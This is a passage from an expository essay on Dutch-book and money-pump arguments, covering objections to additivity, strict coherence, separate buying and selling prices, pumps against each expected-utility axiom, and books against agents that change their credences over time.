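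Brian Hedden pointed out in 2013 that the usual calculation assumes that credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument thus presupposes a significant part of what it is meant to prove. Some incoherent agents can still be exploited, however. Suppose an agent has credences of 50% in A, 30% in B and 90% in "A or B", and credences of 50%, 70% and 10% in their negations. Both calculations then give the prices in the first example, and the exploiter makes 10 cents.

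### Does the agent add up its bets?

Frederic Schick made a different objection in 1986. In the version Armendt sets out, the agent prices the A ticket at 50 cents and the B ticket at 30 cents, each by itself, but doesn't price the pair at 80. Owning both is the same as owning a ticket on "A or B", which the agent prices at 90 cents, so it prices the pair at 90 cents too. The exploiter cannot make a profit, because once it has bought the A ticket for 50 cents, the agent asks 40 for the B ticket.

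People can have good reasons for pricing bets this way. Someone may pay more for one insurance policy with broad cover than for two narrow policies that together cover the same risks. Placing one bet can also affect another. In an example of Hájek's, a man is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics. He might bet on either alone, but betting on Labour makes him less confident of winning a bet on her mood.

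The objection applies to most Dutch books, because most combine several bets. It doesn't apply when one ticket is enough for a sure loss, as when an agent sells for 90 cents a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar.

Skyrms, in *Coherence*, replies that the critics have confused two ways of combining bets. A physical combination pays out the goods from both bets, and those goods may be worth more or less together than apart. A mathematical combination is defined to have, in each outcome, a payoff whose utility is the sum of the two bets' utilities. Skyrms compares the critics' examples to mixing a quart of water with a quart of alcohol, which yields less than two quarts of fluid but is not a counterexample to arithmetic.

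When bets are defined by their utilities, additivity needs only two assumptions. A guaranteed amount of utility must be worth that amount, and replacing part of a combination with something of equal worth must not change the worth of the whole. If an agent values one bet at 2 units and another at 3, the bets can be replaced with guaranteed amounts of 2 and 3. The combination is then a guaranteed 5 units, so the two bets together must also have been worth 5.

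Hájek sees a drawback in this move, which is that it makes the Dutch book unnecessary. The usual way of defining utilities relies on a theorem that an agent with orderly preferences acts as if it had probabilities and utilities, and that theorem already provides an argument for coherent beliefs. Skyrms accepts this connection between utilities and coherent beliefs, and concludes that any serious critic of Dutch books must also challenge utility theory.

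Armendt tries to answer Schick without a full theory of utility. The most natural reason for valuing two bets at less than the sum of their prices is that a double loss hurts more than twice as much as a single loss. But an agent with this attitude should also change its odds when the stake on a single bet doubles. The betting model already assumes that the odds stay the same, on the ground that strength of belief doesn't depend on how much is at stake. So anyone who rejects additivity for this reason must also reject the model's conception of belief.

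Armendt concedes that this reply doesn't help with the agent above, who values the pair at more than the sum. He adds that plausible cases of this kind are harder to find, and leaves it to the critics to show that they are common.

These replies help the philosopher more than the exploiter. The exploiter has to offer dollars or goods, and the agent will judge them in the physical combination in which they arrive. The exploiter can keep the stakes so small that a double loss hardly matters, but then the profit is small too. The exploiter also has to predict how the agent will price the next ticket after selling the last one, and that prediction is part of the behaviour model.

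### Sure gains and defective beliefs

Reversing any Dutch book gives the agent a sure profit, as when a benefactor buys both of Agent A's tickets. Hájek used this symmetry to construct a parallel "Czech Book" argument that rationality requires incoherence, because only incoherent agents are open to sure gains. The theorem supports both arguments equally well, so neither seems to prove anything.

He also broke the tie by letting the agent accept not only prices it considers exactly fair but also better ones, as a sensible agent would. Agent B, whose coherent prices are 60 cents for rain and 40 for dry, would gladly buy the two tickets for 50 and 30, and would make a sure 20 cents. So coherent agents can have sure gains too, if someone offers them such prices. But only incoherent agents will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, because every bet a coherent agent accepts has an average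 payoff of at least zero by its own probabilities.

This restores the argument that incoherence is a fault, but whether an incoherent agent loses money depends on who offers the bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the agent must lose money if it has to bet against an opponent who wants to win and plays as well as possible.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, imagines agents that have beliefs but no preferences. Such an agent would never bet, so it could not lose money, but if it is more confident of P than of "P or Q", something is clearly wrong with its beliefs. He therefore rejects the view that the underlying fault is an inconsistency in the agent's preferences.

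On Christensen's account, a degree of belief "sanctions" certain odds if it gives the believer a reason, other things being equal, to regard them as fair, even if the believer is too cautious to bet. If someone can work out, without any facts about the world, how to inflict a sure loss at a set of odds, the odds are defective, and so is any single set of beliefs that sanctions them all. The Dutch book is evidence of the defect in the beliefs. Christensen regards this argument as intuitive support, not conclusive proof, for treating the rules of probability as a kind of logic for partial belief.

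The encyclopedia objects that Schick's problem arises again, since beliefs might sanction each of two bets without sanctioning the pair. Christensen responded in 2004 by considering only "simple agents", who value nothing but money and value each dollar equally. He argued that incoherent beliefs are defective in these agents and therefore in everyone. The encyclopedia replies that the Dutch book reveals a fault in the simple agent's beliefs and preferences taken together, so the same beliefs might be harmless in an agent with other preferences.

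If Christensen is right, the fault exists whether or not anyone can exploit it, and nobody's probabilities, funds or predictions come into the matter.

### The price of being certain

Suppose an agent is certain of A and pays $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. The agent cannot gain, since it breaks even if A is true and loses $1 if A is false. Its prices are still coherent, because they fit a distribution that gives A probability 1.

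Abner Shimony proposed a stricter test in 1955. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes his definition, by which betting rates fail if, for some choice of stakes, the agent "can at best lose nothing" and loses in at least one possible case. Betting rates that pass are now called strictly coherent. An agent meets this standard if it obeys the rules of probability and is never certain of anything that its evidence doesn't logically guarantee. In *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), Kemeny showed that one extra axiom is exactly what Shimony's test requires, and called that axiom "highly controversial".

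The exploiter who sells the $1 ticket is in the same position as the trader offered a free dry ticket. It cannot lose, but it can gain only if A can be false. Schervish and colleagues use nearly the same case to show that coherent prices can allow an arbitrage.

The same thing happens at the ends of a coherent range. Suppose the agent that prices rain at 60 cents and wind at 70 prices "rain and wind" at exactly 30. An exploiter can buy that ticket, sell the other two and have a dollar left over. If there is rain, wind or both, the dollar exactly covers what the exploiter owes. On a dry, calm day, the exploiter keeps the dollar. The agent's prices imply that such a day has probability zero, and if that is correct, the exploiter has gained nothing.

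Hájek doubts that rationality forbids certainty. The agent can consistently admit that A's falsehood is logically possible and still be sure that A is true. An omniscient God would fail Shimony's test and be "none the worse for it". The test also conflicts with the standard rule for learning, under which an agent becomes certain of the evidence it observes.

Davis and Hobson's weak arbitrage also depends on what is possible. Their free pair of calls cannot lose, and it can pay only if the share could end above 100, just as the exploiter's side of the ticket on A cannot lose and can pay only if A could be false. But the option prices are wrong even if the share cannot end above 100, whereas the agent that is certain of A has made no mistake if A cannot be false.

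Prices that allow only a weak arbitrage can even pass de Finetti's test, because no combination of trades guarantees a gain. This requires an unlimited range of payoffs, as in an example from Schervish and colleagues. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives $1 for each toss, for an average of $2. If an agent correctly prices a ticket on each possible number of tosses, at 50 cents for one toss, 25 cents for two and so on, it can still coherently price the whole game at $2 or any higher amount.

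If the agent says $1.90, an exploiter can buy the game and sell one ticket on a single toss, two on two tosses, and so on up to seven. The tickets bring in $1.93, and the game covers whatever the exploiter owes on them, so the exploiter makes a sure profit of 3 cents. If the agent says $4, the exploiter can sell it the game and expect to make $2. The exploiter can buy tickets to cover long runs of tails, but with any finite number of tickets, a long enough run still produces a loss. The exploiter can therefore profit from a price that is too low without risk, but has to rely on the probabilities to profit from one that is too high.

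### Separate prices for buying and selling

An agent need not buy and sell bets at the same price, just as shops and currency dealers sell for more than they pay. Hájek describes how to read an agent's beliefs from the two prices. If it will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and will sell the ticket for no less than 60 cents, its probability for rain is the whole range from 40% to 60%.

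Suppose the agent in the first example adds a margin to each of its three prices when selling and subtracts the same margin when buying. The exploiter pays the margin on every ticket, so its guaranteed profit per dollar staked falls by that amount and reaches zero at a margin of 3.3 cents.

| Margin | Exploiter pays for A and B | Exploiter receives for "A or B" | Exploiter's sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
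| 0 | 80¢ | 90¢ | 10¢ |
| 2¢ | 84¢ | 88¢ | 4¢ |
| 3.3¢ | 86.7¢ | 86.7¢ | 0 |
| 5¢ | 90¢ | 85¢ | none (a sure loss of 5¢) |

The measure of incoherence is therefore also the smallest uniform margin that protects the agent from a Dutch book. The agent doesn't have to discover which of its prices was wrong or learn anything about A and B. The midpoints of its prices can stay at 50, 30 and 90 cents, even though no probability distribution fits them.

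Hájek credits Cedric Smith with showing in 1961 that an agent with separate buying and selling prices can violate probability theory and still avoid a sure loss. For such agents, obeying the rules of probability is sufficient to avoid a sure loss but not necessary. Peter Walley's 1991 book gives Dutch-book arguments for several constraints that remain. For instance, an agent that will pay 55 cents for a rain ticket and 55 cents for a dry one is sure to lose 10 cents, whatever its selling prices.

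To get this protection, the agent turns down some favorable bets. With a margin of 5 cents, it refuses a ticket on A at 47 cents, and so gives up 3 cents on average if A really has a 50% chance. An agent that will pay nothing for any ticket and sell none for less than its full payout is safe from every Dutch book, as Hájek notes, but only because nobody can profit from its prices.

A wide margin can also make the agent miss a sure gain. Suppose it will pay at most 30 cents for either a rain ticket or a dry ticket. One person offers it the rain ticket for 40 cents, and another offers the dry ticket for 40 cents. The agent judges each offer alone and refuses both, though buying both would have guaranteed it a dollar for 80 cents.

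The margin doesn't protect the agent from an exploiter with better information. At a margin of 3.3 cents, the agent still pays 86.7 cents for a ticket on "A or B". If the true chance is 80%, the agent loses 6.7 cents on average. But the exploiter now has to know that the chance is below 86.7% and accept the risk of losing.

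## Which axioms of preference can a money pump enforce without a probability model?

Expected utility theory has four axioms of preference: transitivity, independence, completeness and continuity. An agent that satisfies all four chooses among gambles as if it were maximising expected utility. An agent that violates one may be open to a money pump, but how certain the exploiter's profit is depends on which axiom the agent violates.

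### Transitivity

If an agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, transitivity requires that it also like A at least as much as C. The professor who met the dean has cyclic preferences, which are the clearest violation of transitivity.

The dean's three swaps fail against a professor who foresees them. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes a pump that works on agents who look ahead. In this example, the dean would begin by demanding $20. If the professor pays, the dean makes no further offers and the professor keeps the full professorship. If not, the dean will offer to swap it for the associate professorship at no charge. If the professor refuses that too, the dean will offer the assistant professorship, also at no charge.

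The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would choose the assistant professorship over the full one. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the assistant professorship. The professor prefers the associate professorship to that, so they would accept the second offer. This means that refusing to pay at the first offer would lead to the associate professorship. The professor prefers the full professorship, even at a cost of $20, so they pay, although they could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

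The loss is certain and involves no chance events, so the dean needs no probabilities. The dean also runs less risk than in the original scheme, where a professor who stopped after the first swap would have left the dean with an assistant professor instead of a full one, which the dean might not have wanted. Here the dean gets the money before any swap, though the professor has to believe that the later offers would come.

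Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* extends the sequence so that the agent pays over $1,000,000 to keep what it already had, provided that being slightly richer doesn't change its preferences. All these pumps assume that an agent with a preference would give up some small amount to satisfy it. An agent that cares only about whole coins might not pay even one. The exploiter can then have it accept a small chance of losing a coin instead. The exploiter gains only some of the time but never loses, so it has a pure arbitrage instead of a sure profit.

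An agent can also violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. The drinker prefers three lumps to one but is indifferent within each of the other pairs. An exploiter can't count on the drinker to accept a swap between options the drinker is indifferent between, let alone pay for it.

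Gustafsson gives two ways around this. The simpler one breaks the ties with small charges. If the drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, then they should prefer one lump to two lumps with a one-cent charge. Adding such charges turns the drinker's preferences into a cycle. But inferring a preference from indifference in this way relies on some of the transitivity the argument is meant to defend. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar.

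The other way uses gambles. Suppose the exploiter rolls a die and offers three tickets, each good for a cup of coffee that depends on the roll.

| Ticket | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Second | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Third | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

The drinker should prefer the first ticket to the second, because the first is better if the die shows 1 or 2 and the drinker can't taste the difference otherwise. For the same reason, the drinker should prefer the second ticket to the third and the third to the first. These preferences form a cycle, which the exploiter can use as a money pump.

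The die need not be fair, and the exploiter need not know how it is loaded. But Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objects that an earlier version of this argument fails if the agent gives one of the events probability zero. If the drinker is sure that the die will never show 1 or 2, the first ticket is no better than the second and the cycle is broken. So the exploiter does need to know which results the drinker considers possible.

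### Pumps that can run again

In *Money pumping*, Armstrong (2009) distinguishes two kinds of pump by where they leave the agent. A strong money pump returns both sides to exactly the assets and lotteries they started with, before any of the lotteries has been drawn. The dean's three swaps are an example, and the dean can repeat them immediately until the professor runs out of money or changes their mind.

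A weak money pump leaves the agent where it would have been if it had never traded, minus the money it has paid, but a lottery may have been drawn along the way. The exploiter can't repeat the trades until the agent has a new lottery, so it must earn enough from each lottery to justify the effort. With a strong pump, the exploiter can accumulate a large sum by taking one cent a round.

Armstrong shows that an agent with complete preferences is safe from strong pumps if and only if those preferences are transitive. If they are both complete and transitive, the agent is safe from weak pumps if and only if they also satisfy independence. Independence is enough because, if the agent traded one lottery for another it preferred, at least one result of the draw must leave it with something better than it would have held without the trade. After that result, the exploiter can't get it to trade back.

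### Independence

Independence requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same in both cases. Many people violate it. Suppose an agent prefers $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing. It also prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000, because it will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. Each option in the second choice is a 34% chance of the matching option in the first and a 66% chance of nothing, since 34% of 33/34 is 33%. The economist Maurice Allais used a similar example in 1953 to challenge expected utility theory.

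An exploiter can use these preferences to build a weak pump. The agent starts with a ticket that has a 34% chance of paying $24,000, and pays one cent to swap it for one with a 33% chance of paying $27,000. Both tickets depend on the same first draw, which succeeds 34% of the time. If it fails, both tickets are worthless and the agent has lost a cent. If it succeeds, the original ticket is certain to pay $24,000, while the new one pays $27,000 only if a second draw succeeds, which has a 33/34 chance. The agent now prefers the certain $24,000 and pays another cent to swap back. Either way, it ends up with what the original ticket would have paid, minus one or two cents.

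This loss is certain, and the exploiter doesn't need to know the true probabilities. If the first draw really succeeded 90% of the time, the exploiter would still make either one cent or two. The exploiter only needs to know what probabilities the agent believes, because the agent's preferences depend on them.

However, the exploiter needs the agent to swap back. An agent who refuses leaves the exploiter with a claim to $24,000 and a debt to the agent of $27,000 if the second draw succeeds.

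| Draws | Chance | Exploiter's profit if the agent swaps back | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fails | 66% | 1¢ | 1¢ |
| Both succeed | 33% | 2¢ | −$2,999.99 |
| First succeeds, second fails | 1% | 2¢ | $24,000.01 |
| Average | | 1.34¢ | −$749.99 |

If the agent refuses the second swap, the exploiter loses about $750 on average, because the agent has paid one cent for a ticket worth $750 more than the old one. At a cent a swap, the scheme makes money on average only if the chance of a refusal is below about 1 in 56,000. If the agent would pay $100 for each swap, the exploiter can tolerate a 17% chance of refusal. The exploiter can't remove this risk by having the agent promise to swap back, because before the first draw the agent prefers the ticket it would be promising to give up.

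An agent that looks ahead has good reason to refuse the first swap, because it would end up paying two cents to get its own ticket back. In Gustafsson's pump for independence, as in the one for cycles, the exploiter therefore collects payment at the start. This time the agent already holds the 33% chance of $27,000, and the exploiter offers to leave for one cent. If the agent refuses and the first draw succeeds, the exploiter will offer it $24,000 for its ticket.

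The agent knows that it would accept the $24,000, so refusing to pay would turn its ticket into a 34% chance of $24,000. It would rather pay a cent and have a 33% chance of $27,000, so it pays, though it could have kept its ticket for free by refusing both offers.

This version is much safer for the exploiter. If the agent pays, the exploiter gains a cent and holds no position. If the agent refuses to pay and later sells, the exploiter buys a ticket worth about $26,200 on average for $24,000. The purchase is profitable on average but carries a 1 in 34 chance of losing the whole $24,000, so the threat is believable only if the exploiter can bear that loss. If the agent refuses both offers, nobody gains or loses anything.

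The best-known version of Allais's own example needs a more complicated pump. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences don't show how they would choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, so the exploiter can't predict what they would do after the first draw succeeded.

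Gustafsson solves this with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets the 11% chance of $1 million, and if it lands tails, the gamble with three possible results. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to exchange whichever gamble the agent holds for the alternative it prefers to that gamble, at a price of, say, $2. The agent would accept either way. But before the toss, the agent has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the exchange. The exchange would only cost it $2, so it will pay $1 in advance to prevent the offer.

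The agent loses that dollar whatever happens. The exploiter still doesn't need to know the true chances, but does need to know the agent's beliefs more exactly than before. If the agent thought the coin was biased, the exchanges would change the agent's overall chances, and the agent might welcome them.

### Completeness

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. An agent that can't compare an apple with an orange has a gap in its preferences. A small change to one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. If the apple now costs a cent, an indifferent agent will choose the orange, but an agent with a gap may still be unable to choose.

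The obvious pump starts with the agent holding an apple. The exploiter offers to swap it for an orange, and then to swap the orange for an apple if the agent pays a cent. The agent's preferences permit each swap. If it makes both, it ends up with an apple again and one cent less than it started with.

But the agent's preferences don't require it to make either swap. If it makes the first and refuses the second, the exploiter has only exchanged an orange for an apple. Suppose oranges cost three cents more than apples, and the agent accepts each offer half the time. The exploiter then makes one cent a quarter of the time and loses three cents a quarter of the time. To expect a profit, the exploiter has to know the price of fruit and how the agent chooses when its preferences don't settle the choice.

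Gustafsson tries to close this loophole with a sequence of four offers. The exploiter first offers to leave if the agent pays one cent. If the agent refuses, the price rises to two cents. If it refuses again, the exploiter offers an orange for the apple. If it refuses that too, the exploiter repeats the offer but charges a cent.

The argument relies on a rule of precaution, under which an agent shouldn't take a path that could leave it worse off than the alternative and can't leave it better off. The agent should accept the free orange, because refusing could lead it to pay a cent for one and can't lead to anything it prefers to an orange. When being left alone costs two cents, the agent has a gap between paying and ending up with an orange, so it might do either. Refusing to pay one cent could therefore lead it to pay two, and can't lead to anything it prefers to an apple at a cost of one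 cent. So it should pay the first cent, even though it could have kept the apple for nothing.

The agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has refused a free orange, for example, it won't later pay for one. Under this rule, it can refuse all four offers and keep its apple without acting against a preference, because it has no preference between the apple and what it refuses.

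In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns this idea into a formal rule for choosing between plans. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that if the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, and it knows what offers may come, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events are involved. Petersen was defending Elliott Thornley's proposal to use preference gaps in designing AI systems that are willing to be shut down.

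The part about sure gains matters because an agent could also avoid the pump by refusing every swap between things it can't compare. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023) describes an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom, so it never trades. Wentworth once thought such an agent needn't be doing anything wrong, but came to believe that incomplete preferences lead to strategies that are worse than some alternative. If someone offered this agent a mushroom pizza for its anchovy one, and then an anchovy pizza and a dollar for the mushroom one, it would refuse the first swap and miss a free dollar. An agent following Petersen's rule would foresee both offers and accept them.

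Gustafsson replies that an agent may follow a rule like Petersen's but isn't irrational if it breaks it. By the time the agent is asked to pay a cent for an orange, the free orange is no longer available, and what the agent could have had earlier is irrelevant to the choice. The agent doesn't prefer the apple it holds to an orange that costs a cent, so it is hard to see why accepting would be irrational. On this view, a cautious agent should allow for the chance that it will break the rule.

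This may be enough to show that incomplete preferences are irrational, if rational choice must ignore past options. But it is of little use to the exploiter, because an agent that reliably refuses to pay keeps its money whether or not rationality requires it to refuse.

The rule might still push the agent towards complete preferences, if each choice restricts the next until the agent behaves as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Petersen argues that this confuses what an agent did with what it could have done. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and an observer can then predict where it will stop, but that doesn't mean the mule preferred hay. If the agent meets options it had never considered, its earlier choices can restrict later ones, but Petersen proves a limit to this, so some gaps always remain.

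Completeness matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's full arguments for transitivity and independence assume it, though the most direct pumps don't. Without completeness, an exploiter can still punish a cycle of preferences, including the coffee drinker's cycle of tickets, or a reversal like the one between $24,000 and $27,000. But the exploiter can't punish subtler violations, such as preferring A to B and B to C but having no opinion about how A compares with C.

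### Continuity

Continuity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. The axiom therefore rules out treating any outcome as so bad, or so good, that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Someone who likes two candy bars more than one, but wouldn't accept any risk of sudden death, however small, for the second bar, violates this axiom.

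Suppose an agent would rather lose $2 than run any risk, however small, of losing its house. It will therefore pay $1 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the house, and also $1 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Such an agent is quasi-exploitable, meaning that it will make a fixed payment for an arbitrarily small change in its chances.

This is not a sure loss, because the agent still has a house in the rare case in which it would otherwise have lost it. The exploiter has sold it insurance for a dollar. If replacing the house costs $300,000 and the risk is one in a million, the cover costs the exploiter 30 cents on average. If the risk is really one in 100,000, the cover costs $3 on average, and the exploiter expects to lose $2 on every sale. The exploiter doesn't need an exact probability, but it does need to be right that the probability is below about 1 in 300,000. Smaller risks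 leave more room for error, though very small probabilities are hard to check.

The opposite violation is paying a fixed price for any chance, however small, of some wonderful prize. An exploiter who sells tickets to such an agent has the same problem, since one of the tickets may win.

Gustafsson describes the argument for continuity as "almost" a money-pump argument. It also relies on the principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for something arbitrarily likely to be what one already had. He allows that this may be less plausible than the principle behind ordinary money pumps, that one shouldn't knowingly pay for what one could keep for free. An agent that considers one outcome infinitely worse than another could defend the payment as reducing the risk of the worse outcome, but it would then have to pay any finite price for the same tiny reduction, which he calls fanatical.

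*Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of an agent that compares gambles by their chance of the worst possible outcome, turning to the next worst only to break ties. If its ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive, its preferences satisfy every axiom except continuity, and no money pump, however well designed, can inflict a sure loss on it. An exploiter can profit from this agent only by taking on the risks it is trying to avoid.

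| Axiom | The agent's loss | Probabilities the exploiter needs | What else the exploiter must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, broken by a cycle | Sure, and repeatable if each swap restores the starting position | None | The agent will make every swap, or will pay at the start because it expects the later offers |
| Transitivity, broken with ties | Sure | Only which events the agent thinks possible | The agent judges gambles by comparing them event by event |
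| Independence | Sure, once per lottery | The agent's own, right or wrong | The agent will swap back after the draw, or will pay in advance to avoid a later offer |
| Completeness | Avoidable | None for the pump itself | The agent will accept something worse than an option it has turned down, or will pay for fear of doing so |
| Continuity | A fixed payment for an arbitrarily small benefit, with no sure loss | An upper limit on the true risk | The exploiter can pay if the rare event happens |

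## What must the exploiter know about the agent's future behaviour?

The pumps for independence and completeness don't require the exploiter to forecast events, but most of them work only if the agent accepts a particular offer later. Dutch books have the same weakness when the exploiter offers the bets at different times.

### A book against a change of mind

David Lewis devised the best-known Dutch book of this kind, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. It applies to agents that violate conditionalization. Under this rule, an agent that learns E and nothing more should give H the credence it previously gave H on the supposition that E is true.

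Suppose an agent gives E a 50% chance, and gives H a 60% chance if E is true. Tomorrow the agent will find out whether E is true, and if it is, will price a $1 ticket on H at 40 cents. Today the exploiter sells the agent two bets. The first costs 60 cents, pays $1 if E and H are both true, and is refunded if E is false. The second costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if E is true. The agent considers both prices fair.

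If E is false, the exploiter refunds the 60 cents and keeps the 10. If E is true, the exploiter loses 10 cents on the second ticket but buys the conditional bet back for 40 cents, which is 20 less than the agent paid for it. Either way the exploiter makes 10 cents. It needs no opinion about E or H, but it does need to be right that the agent will sell the bet back for 40 cents if E is true.

| What the agent does if E is true | Exploiter's profit if E is true | Exploiter's profit if E is false |
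|---|---|---|
| Prices H at 40¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ |
| Keeps H at 60¢ | −10¢ | +10¢ |
| Raises H to 80¢ | −30¢ | +10¢ |
| Refuses to trade | −50¢ if H is true, +50¢ if not | +10¢ |

If the agent stays at 60 cents, the exploiter gains nothing by buying back and has only bet 10 cents against E at even odds. If the agent moves to 80 cents, buying back brings the exploiter's loss to 30 cents. The exploiter can leave the conditional bet open instead, but then it is gambling on whether H is true.

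For this reason, as Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the exploiter is guaranteed a profit only if the agent has committed itself in advance to a particular change of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a partial way round this, a side bet on the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it would drop to 40 cents on learning E, and thinks that otherwise it would stay at 60. It therefore gives "E is true and I stay at 60" a 5% chance, and will sell for one cent a ticket that pays 20 cents in that case. With this ticket the exploiter makes 9 cents whatever happens, provided 40 and 60 are the only possibilities. If the agent moves to 80 instead, the exploiter loses 31 cents.

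The exploiter also needs to know what the agent might learn. Dmitri Gallow showed that even an agent that follows the rule can lose money if the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose a number is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the agent will learn either that it is 1 or 2, or that it is 2 or 3. The agent's credence that the number is 2 is one third today and will be one half tomorrow either way. An exploiter who foresees this can buy a ticket on 2 from the agent for 33 cents and sell it back for 50.

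The exploiter needs a complete list of the opinions the agent might have in the future, but not their probabilities. Catonini and Lanzani discuss a 2023 result of Richard Pettigrew's that an exploiter can make a book against the agent exactly when the agent's credences today lie outside the range spanned by the credences it might have tomorrow. The result holds at least when no discovery rules out any of the possibilities the agent is betting on. If an agent prices a ticket at 60 cents today and will price it somewhere between 30 and 50 tomorrow, the exploiter can sell the agent the ticket today and buy it back tomorrow for a profit of at least 10 cents. If tomorrow's price could be anything from 40 to 80, this trade no longer guarantees a profit.

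### How much can such a book take?

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the book that uses three trades, and in which the exploiter doesn't need even that list. In the example, suppose the agent gives H a 30% chance if E is false, and will keep to that if it learns that E is false. Its price for H is 45 cents today, halfway between 60 and 30, and will be either 40 or 30 cents tomorrow, an average of 35.

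The exploiter sells the agent an H ticket for 45 cents. For 35 cents, it buys from the agent a contract that pays whatever the agent's price for H is tomorrow. Tomorrow it spends that payment on an H ticket from the agent, which covers the ticket it sold. It keeps 10 cents regardless of whether E or H is true.

The exploiter can see both prices it needs today. But the agent asks 35 cents for the contract only because it knows how it will update. An agent that wrongly expected to follow the rule would ask 45 cents, and these trades would make no profit. The agent must also be willing to sell tomorrow at the price it announces then.

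The 10 cents is the gap between the agent's current prediction and the average of its expected future predictions. When a prediction covers many possible results, Reason and colleagues measure the gap by the total-variation distance D, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions give to any one event. They prove that the largest fraction of the agent's wealth that a book of this kind can be certain to take is

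D / (1 + D).

The denominator comes from a requirement that the agent have enough money at every stage to cover the most it could owe on the contracts it has sold, without counting on anything it might receive from other contracts. An agent that starts with $1.10 has $1 left after the first two trades, just enough to cover a contract on which it could owe up to $1. Its loss is 10 cents out of $1.10, or about 9%.

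No other set of trades at the agent's prices guarantees a larger loss. If the agent starts with wealth 1, a sure loss L can be at most D times the spread between the best and worst results of the bets on H it makes before the news arrives. The limit on what the agent may owe keeps that spread to at most 1 − L, so L is at most D(1 − L), and therefore at most D/(1 + D). Even when D is at its maximum of 1, the sure loss is no more than half the agent's wealth.

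### Why the exploiter may not know more than the agent

Someone who has seen a coin land heads can bet on heads against someone who hasn't and be certain of winning. This doesn't show that the loser's beliefs were faulty, so philosophers usually require that the exploiter know no more than the agent.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, think the rule needs adjusting. The exploiter should be allowed to use any evidence the agent has, even if the agent is staring at the coin and hasn't updated its beliefs. The exploiter should also share the agent's limits. If the agent can't solve some very hard computational problems, losing to someone who can solve them is little evidence that it is irrational. For the same reason, a loss should count against the agent only if it could have foreseen how its opinions would change. If a neurosurgeon secretly tampers with its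 brain overnight, an exploiter who knew of the plan can profit from the new prices, but the agent hasn't reasoned badly.

The rule limits only what a loss can prove, so an exploiter who just wants the agent's money can still benefit from knowing more than the agent does.

### When an agent expects to change its mind

Van Fraassen used a Dutch book over time to defend the principle of Reflection. In the version that Zollman and Dorst discuss, an agent's credence today must equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. Many philosophers who accept the Dutch-book argument for the rules of probability reject his argument for Reflection, because people sometimes have good reason to distrust their future opinions.

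William Talbott describes a woman who is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She has it about one night in ten, and expects that in a year she will have forgotten last night's dinner and will put the chance at 10%. An exploiter could sell her a ticket that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti for 99 cents now, then buy it back for 10 cents in a year. Yet she would be silly to lower her credence today. Christopher Hitchcock answers that the exploiter may need information that she no longer has, which would break the rule of equal knowledge.

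That answer doesn't work for David Christensen's example of a man who has just taken a drug whose only effect will be to convince him, in an hour, that he can fly. His memory will be fine, and he knows all about the drug. The exploiter can now buy from him, for next to nothing, a ticket that pays a dollar if he can fly, and sell it back to him in an hour for nearly a dollar. The man can foresee this loss, but he should still believe now that he can't fly. A foreseeable loss over time can therefore come from a fault in the later beliefs and not in the present ones.

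An agent may also be unsure what its own credences are. In Zollman and Dorst's main example, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent will be certain of heads tomorrow, and if it lands tails, the agent will still give heads 50%. The average is 75%, which violates Reflection. Today the exploiter pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. If the agent's price tomorrow is a dollar, the coin landed heads, and the exploiter waits to collect. If the price is still 50 cents, the coin landed tails, and the exploiter sells the agent two worthless tickets on heads at 50 cents each. The exploiter makes 50 cents either way. This doesn't break the rule of equal knowledge, because the exploiter learns how the coin landed from the agent's price.

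The agent could learn from its price too. If it notices that it is about to quote 50 cents, it can work out that the coin landed tails and quote zero. Zollman and Dorst see a dilemma here. If the agent learns from its own actions, it stops violating Reflection as soon as it acts in a way that reveals its beliefs, but if it doesn't, the exploiter can take its money.

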